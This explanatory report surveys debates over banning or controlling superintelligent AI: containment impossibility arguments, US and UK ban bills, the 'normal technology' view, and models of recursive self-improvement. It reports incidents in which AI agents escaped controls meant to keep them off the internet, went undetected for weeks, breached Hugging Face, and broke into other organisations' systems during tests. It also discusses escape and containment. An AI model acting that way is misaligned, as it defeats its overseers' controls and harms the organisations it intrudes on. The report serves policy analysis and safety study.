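1. Suppose that a test, Harm(R, D), always decides correctly whether program R, given data D, will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I for which you want to know whether T finishes.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I without doing any damage and, if T finishes, then does something harmful.
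4. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and only then.
5. Applying Harm to the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. Since no test can do this for every T, Harm cannot exist.

They apply this to superintelligence by assuming it could run any program, so containing it would require a test that works on every program.

The proof does not depend on intelligence, however. The same construction shows that no test can decide for every program whether it will delete a file, yet programmers still write software that is certain not to delete any, because they do not need a verdict on every possible program. They can restrict what a program may do, for example by giving it a time limit so that it always stops. They can use a test with three results, "safe", "harmful" and "cannot tell", and run only programs rated "safe". They can also prove facts about a particular design. In 2009,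 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.

Proofs of this kind are far from covering a large AI model. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of code written with verification in mind, while a leading model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote. A proof also needs an exact specification, and none exists for "does not harm people". These serious practical obstacles are a better reason to doubt containment than the theorem is. Research might overcome them, though it could not overcome a mathematical impossibility.

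The theorem also poses a problem for supporters of a ban. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, for similar reasons, no general test can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. A regulator enforcing a ban would have to rely on cautious substitutes for a general test, as would a developer trying to contain a system.

### Yampolskiy's uncontrollability thesis

Roman Yampolskiy, whose scale of obedience Uuk and colleagues use, holds that people will never fully control advanced AI. He argues this in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), where he gathers impossibility results from several fields. One of his arguments is that no machine can obey every order literally, because it could obey the order "Disobey!" only by disobeying. That is true, but people can control a machine well enough without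 being able to give it paradoxical orders.

His argument from unpredictability has more practical weight. Anyone who could foresee every decision of a superintelligence would have to be as intelligent as it is. But a safety engineer only needs to know that the system will stay within certain limits. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will make a legal move without knowing which one, because its programmers built in the rules. It is still an open question whether developers can build such limits into a system that acts in the world, where there is no complete list of legal moves.

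Yampolskiy also stresses that safeguards have to hold indefinitely. If a superintelligence had a 1% chance of escaping each year, its chance of escaping within a century would be about 63%. But this assumes the annual risk stays constant. If improving safeguards halved that risk every year, the total chance of escape would never exceed 2%.

None of this proves that control is impossible. Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is more defensible. He says nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and those who want to build one should have to show it first. That is a reasonable demand where a mistake could be permanent. It supports a prohibition that lasts until someone meets that burden more strongly than it supports a permanent one.

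### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for the first sort of prohibition. Under the statement, the ban would stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A March 2026 draft Senate bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres quotes this wording (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. According to Miotti, so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

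These terms resemble OpenAI's capability thresholds, and the main difference is who decides. OpenAI asks the developer for a demonstration, while the statement requires scientists to agree and the public to consent. The statement does not specify how to measure agreement or consent. It has no legal force, and so far it has mainly given legislators a text to cite.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

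Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the first of the bills on 3 September 2026, and introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and in the House the next day. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce the rules.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that could easily be modified to do so. Existing chatbots arguably met that description. The later version, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, covers AI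 that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as well as AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

Even the narrower definition covers systems well below what people usually mean by superintelligence, because it does not require a system to surpass the best humans, or to surpass anyone by a wide margin. If "human" in the bill means a typical person, the bill would ban a system only slightly better than AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it.

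The bill also forbids systems with traits that might lead to superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. The pause would take effect sooner than the ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the new department would adjust each year. Until the department had staff and rules in place, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that much computation in 2023, so the pause would halt work at every leading developer.

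Under the bill, individuals who recklessly broke the main prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit their assets. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

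In early November both versions were still in committee. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda. The sponsors must reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

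Trump would likely veto the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence. In a speech to the United Nations the week the bill was unveiled, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills before Congress that would let the government block individual dangerous models without a general ban. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also planned a bill on superintelligence.

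### Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. In ControlAI's draft, these are the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence.

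This definition is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to apply in advance. A developer would need to know whether a system could defeat the British state without waiting to see whether it did. The bill therefore depends on restricting "precursors". ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ in detail from the bill Sobel introduced, names four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A developer who materially improved one of these skills would be presumed to have created a substantial risk of superintelligence. To convict the developer of recklessness, a court would still have to find that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. A developer could not plead good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code.

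The draft also makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research, meaning research in which AI systems help determine the aims or methods and no person has approved each important stage beforehand. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Miotti says ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence while other AI development continues. These rules may make that difficult, because a model that gets better at programming usually also gets better at finding security flaws.

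The bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government sponsorship, and such bills rarely get enough parliamentary time. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government called a ban the wrong approach. Ministers were considering narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq, in *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, expected it to go little further.

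### A ban in one country

A national ban would not stop developers in other countries, and The Standard notes the common objection that slowing American companies could make the country less competitive. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against anyone else's superintelligence. Sobel's bill would commit Britain to working for a treaty. Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements and to deter countries that stay outside them. He argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. If governments believe that, they have a reason to stop even if their rivals do not, but if they think the winner could keep control, each has a reason to continue.

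Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest terms. They would place every large collection of AI chips under international monitoring, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, since these would let people do more with fewer chips. If a country refused to comply and secretly built a large data centre, they think other countries should be prepared to destroy it, even at the risk of war. This policy makes sense only if extinction is about as likely as they believe, and countries would need a way to find hidden data centres.

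## The view that AI will remain controllable by ordinary means

Some researchers think people can stay in control of AI without a ban or a limit on its capabilities. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They expect the same of AI, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

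They limit the claim to the foreseeable future, so their argument does not prove that superintelligence would be safe. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and that planning around it distracts from risks people can identify.

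### Intelligence and power

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, control depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Intelligence alone does not bring power. For example, a bank's cleverest analyst cannot move customers' money without the right permissions.

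On this account, people lose control in two steps. AI systems first gain power as they become more capable, then use that power against human interests. Alignment researchers try to prevent the second step by giving powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first by restricting what even a very capable system can access and do.

A simulation offers some support for this view. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) compares a "superintelligent" agent with weaker ones. In the hardest digital scenario, its advantage over the weakest agent was about 77-fold, but chokepoints in the environment cut this to 18-fold. In a physical scenario, they cut the advantage from 82-fold to 43-fold. The remaining advantages are still large, and a simulated agent cannot exploit a loophole that the simulation leaves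 out.

The harder problem is that a system may gain power nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents used their skill at finding security flaws to get past controls meant to keep them off the internet. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out on their own. They treat this as a specific danger that, like biological weapons or military AI, needs specific defences, and they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

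They also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. A human partner can hardly improve on a chess program's moves, but they attribute this to the machine's speed, which matters in few other real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people keep overall command. This arrangement works only while people can still judge the results. In Dean Ball's imagined company, where human managers only slow things down, the managers might keep their formal authority but have little real control.

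### Why adoption is slow

New AI methods affect society only after developers turn them into products and people reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories had to change their layouts, management and training to benefit from it. AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

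People can also be slow to use a product after it becomes available. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still predicted a transformation over decades.

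Slow adoption helps against a gradual loss of control because it gives institutions time to notice mistakes before they depend on a system. It helps much less against a system that can do damage without anyone adopting it. Even if a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system, an attacker can use one against it immediately. *AI is not normal technology* criticises the argument that, because its impacts will be gradual, AI resembles past technologies.

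### Danger inside the laboratory

The breach at Hugging Face directly tests the argument from slow adoption. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause of the breach was a research model that the company used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards in a security evaluation. No customer had adopted the model, so slow adoption did not prevent the breach.

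Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and therefore how fast systems could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

They still think the breach supports their emphasis on control, because known methods would have prevented it. They want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into better controls, practical tools based on existing research, and standards for how AI companies organise themselves. In their view, extra money is likely to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

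But their confidence has fallen. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later they called it an unsolved problem and were "cautiously optimistic" that, with enough investment, it could keep pace with AI capabilities. This brings them closer to Altman and Amodei, although they do not make AI progress conditional on first showing that the safeguards work.

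Critics think even this revised view fails if AI begins to improve itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a self-improvement loop will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce systems that make the limits sceptics describe irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the machine, such as the time drug trials take. Their reply is more convincing about economic change than about sudden loss of control, because a system that escapes from a laboratory does not have to wait for such trials.

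### Resilience

Since nobody can forecast AI's effects reliably, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning many layers of ordinary defence and the ability to recover when some fail. For example, better software security is useful whether the attacker is a person, a criminal using AI or an AI agent acting on its own. Narayanan summarises the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides prepared for the World Bank.

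The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts resilience with "extraordinary" government intervention. Downes, who disagrees with it, quotes the three features it objects to in an essay from May 2026: such intervention restricts activity because of anticipated harms, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for harm, and bypasses normal processes of government. Resilience also needs political effort, and the Knight essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

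Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If three defences each stop 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. If they share the same weakness, as many as one in ten may get through. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this concern about essential institutions that rely on the same models or infrastructure, where one fault could spread to all of them.

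A wave of AI-driven attacks in October 2026 showed both the danger of such attacks and the value of simple precautions. According to Silicon Prairies' *The World’s Biggest Hacking Target is Still “123456”*, the worst attacks came through PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The National Security Agency told organisations that could not fix two PHP flaws to take their systems offline. That month, a hacker also claimed to have taken 8.8 million records from Denmark's population registry through a contractor's account with the password "123456". A better password would stop that kind of intrusion, but not an attack through a flaw in shared software.

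Disconnecting systems can do serious harm too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore recommends two kinds of resilience: preserving the conditions that allow people to contain an AI system, and ensuring that society can survive the containment measures, which may include shutting down critical infrastructure. For example, a hospital that can work without the internet can keep treating patients if it has to disconnect during an attack. These preparations require neither a slowdown nor a solution to alignment. They might not be enough against a superintelligence, because a sufficiently capable adversary might find a weakness in every layer of defense.

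### LeCun's two claims

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that large language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. He also makes the logically independent claim that developers can build AI that pursues only the objectives people set.

LeCun doubts language models partly because they produce text one small piece at a time, and he has argued in lectures that errors accumulate. If each piece has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be correct about 37% of the time. He also thinks that systems learn too little about the physical world from text.

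The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system cannot repair them. Current systems can test their work and correct mistakes, so errors need not build up in this way. Their success does not refute LeCun's broader claim, since they rely on more than plain text prediction. But even if that claim is true, it offers limited reassurance, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence in every field.

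LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that would predict the results of possible actions, give each predicted result a penalty and choose the plan with the lowest total. Designers would fix part of the penalty calculation so that learning could not alter it. They could, for example, assign a very high penalty to injuring someone, and the system would reject any plan that it predicted would cause injury.

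The design would make a system's objectives more explicit than those of a language model, but it would work only if the system's predictions were accurate and its objectives covered everything that mattered. Wiener's bottle factory also pursued exactly the objective its owner had set. LeCun expects engineers to refine such safeguards through experience, as they did with jet engines, so his answer depends on developers getting enough chances to learn from failure. His design is also for a different kind of machine from the language models that leading developers now sell, so it would not make those models safe if they became extremely capable.

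### Doubting the threat while favouring rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that superintelligence is close, but he has long favoured regulation. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, he called for a safety review, similar to the one for new medicines, before companies release AI widely, and for an agency to monitor systems afterwards.

Marcus sees the weakness of current AI as a reason for caution, since a system can be too unreliable to trust without being anywhere near superintelligent. In *Three reactions to Anthropics’s latest apologia*, written after Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, he blamed machines with "no real comprehension of what they are doing" and the human error that had given them internet access. He added that society was racing ahead with AI although "we have no idea how to control it".

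Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, expresses a similar doubt, calling the extinction scenario a fantasy, but argues that independent experts should test and approve at least the more powerful systems under government standards. Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of laws aimed at hypothetical future systems. A legal review in Jotwell summarises their objection as a fear that lawmakers would choose the wrong targets. Yet they support liability for AI companies, so they do not oppose regulation in general.

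### Which predictions have held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit they were wrong to expect companies to take basic precautions. Their prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence of superhuman persuasion, but people often give to charity willingly, so donating may not be against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to donation-based tests in 2025, before this result.

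Kapoor and Narayanan's account of economic change has held up better. A critic they answer in their May 2026 essay accepts that the economic evidence so far fits a normal general-purpose technology, although he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological risks. They also say that the recent incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because rogue agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

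Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* makes a similar case by comparing the breach with the Morris worm of 1988. A graduate student released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug caused it to overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The accident led institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. But the article also quotes Ball's warning that OpenAI's agents had operated "undetected for weeks", and people can learn from early incidents only if they catch the agents involved.

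### What would change the sceptics' minds?

A new model with impressive test scores would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds, because they expect AI's social effects to be slow even when its capabilities improve quickly. Recursive self-improvement would matter more. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves it. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. If agents developed those abilities, it would be a much harder test of the claim that outside obstacles would still slow them down.

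Marcus gave a more specific list in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by 2029. Marcus would lose if AI could do at least three of five things: understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

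## How fast AI could improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Researchers now use I. J. Good's term "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Whether one could happen depends on a few quantities, most of which nobody has measured well.

AI systems could speed up progress in hardware or in software. Better chips take years to arrive because companies have to design and manufacture them and build data centres for them, but a better training method can contribute to further research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

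### How the feedback loop works

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. If AI systems could do the same work, a company could run far more of them than it could hire people. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average, a rough measure of one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million automated researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

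Automated researchers would make their own software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. The larger workforce would then improve the software again. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, companies have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. AI self-improvement accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty.

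### The growth model

Chan and colleagues describe this contest with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress; if λ is lower, it achieves less, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software gets better.

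Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which the software improves in a given time:

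(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

For their main example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each time the software doubles in quality, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace of software progress. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

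Now suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0. Each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and nine doublings take about 75 months. The table compares these cases with steady growth.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | about 2 weeks | 4.5 months | about 14 months |
| All nine doublings | about 17 months | about 41 months | about 75 months |
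| Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start | about 11 times | the same | about 0.3 times |

All three columns start at today's pace. If a company suddenly added millions of automated researchers to its thousands of human ones, the first doubling might be much shorter. Even with r at 0.8, progress could therefore surge after full automation before slowing down.

The λ of 1.40 in the main example is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ is at most 1 in the standard version of the model, which Ord describes. Historical growth rates are mainly evidence about the ratio of λ to β, so a lower λ might come with a lower β, which would leave r unchanged but still change the timing. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, r is again 1.39, but the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months.

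### How uncertain r is

The estimates behind this example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three fields of AI. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, are much wider. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) both include values below 1. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09 and the other from 0.38 to 2.71.

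These intervals do not cover every source of error. Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort from the number of papers published in a field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

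They also estimated r from OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since late 2022. In logarithmic units, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, computing power by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, total effort grew by about 1.15 a year. This makes r about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, almost exactly on the dividing line.

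These numbers are also hard to apply to an explosion. Researchers estimated them during years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress they credit to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and these could raise r.

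Another flaw in the model is that it treats better software as a larger workforce, while people who worry about superintelligence are mainly concerned with smarter systems. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. A small gain in intelligence might matter more than a large gain in numbers, and nobody knows how many extra copies would match a given gain in intelligence.

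### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models on expensive chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company added millions of automated researchers but no chips, the lack of computing power for experiments might limit how much its research sped up.

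Economists would ask whether labour and computing power (compute) are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing them more carefully. If they are strong complements, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do without more compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that the two are substitutes in their basic model, but complements in a version that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced models. If useful experiments have to grow along with those models, the data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

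Some evidence indicates that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

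How much difference a bottleneck makes depends on its strength. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which labour and compute are moderately complementary. If they have equal weight, the formula is:

Research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ (rho) at −0.2, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour increases indefinitely. Output can never exceed (½)^(−5), or 32, times its starting level, however many superintelligent researchers a company adds. With ρ at −0.5, the limit would be 4 times. Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. A 30-fold limit would rule out an endless explosion, but it would still allow ten years of software progress at today's pace to happen in four months.

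Ho and Whitfill make the milder assumption that extra labour always helps, but helps less if compute does not grow with it. They attribute about two thirds of research output to compute, so a fixed supply of chips cuts r to about a third of its value. Their central estimates then fall from 1.2–1.9 to roughly 0.4–0.6, well below 1. The 17-month figure depends heavily on leaving out this correction, as Chan and colleagues do in their worked example. They discuss compute separately and call the evidence mixed.

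Some models of AI self-improvement do not account for limits on the compute available for training or experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it cannot show when such limits would prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI developers may also run short of data. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid much of this problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, since a program can change a training procedure and measure the effect, but it suits biology less well because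 laboratory experiments may take weeks and give ambiguous results.

Tasks that AI cannot do may limit how fast research goes overall. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly, while people do the other 10% at their usual speed. Research then goes only ten times faster. To keep accelerating it, AI has to keep taking over new tasks. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an explosion is still possible if AI takes over tasks fast enough in both software and hardware, but nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

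Partial automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until little room for improvement is left. If a piece of code uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double that. An outsider who saw only the spurt might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. In the example with r at 1.39, software quality eventually doubles every two weeks, so it would have to double about six times during a single three-month run. The equation assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the next, but a new model can't help with research until it is trained. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear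 by how much.

### The time each cycle takes

Ord shows how much this waiting time matters. Taken literally, the equation with r at 1.39 implies that the first nine doublings take about 17 months and, because each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, that infinitely many more fit into the following two months. On a graph, software quality would approach a vertical line, or asymptote, at about 19 months. Hardly anyone in the field expects this to happen, but the shape of the curve has influenced how people imagine an intelligence explosion.

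The vertical line appears because the equation treats progress as continuous. In reality, each AI system has to be ready before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below one week, for example, at most about 52 cycles fit into a year. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, however large, so the total after a year is also finite.

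Growth can run to a vertical asymptote only if two conditions hold:

- The cycles become shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
- The improvements from all those cycles add up to an unlimited total.

A simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. In it, AI systems design faster computers and then run on them. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only if the cycles shrink quickly enough. If they took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total would grow without limit, and speed would always remain finite.

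Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations of self-improving AI can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent may need only seconds to rewrite the software tools around a model, but that improves a small part of the system and would soon stop helping. Better initial training takes months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off as it approached some limit.

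Ord's paper also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent in the equation, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, and they are almost identical in the examples above because β is close to 1. Elsewhere they can differ a lot. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 but the exponent is 1.5.

Even if AI made research only ten times faster and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress would happen every year. The people overseeing these systems would have a tenth of the time to study each advance.

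### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies' own figures show rapid automation. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

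None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. A company can produce more code without making more discoveries, and a tiny share may still be small after growing 100-fold. Even the 26% implies only a modest acceleration by itself. If that work was typical and people spent all the time they saved on the remaining work, output would rise by about 35%.

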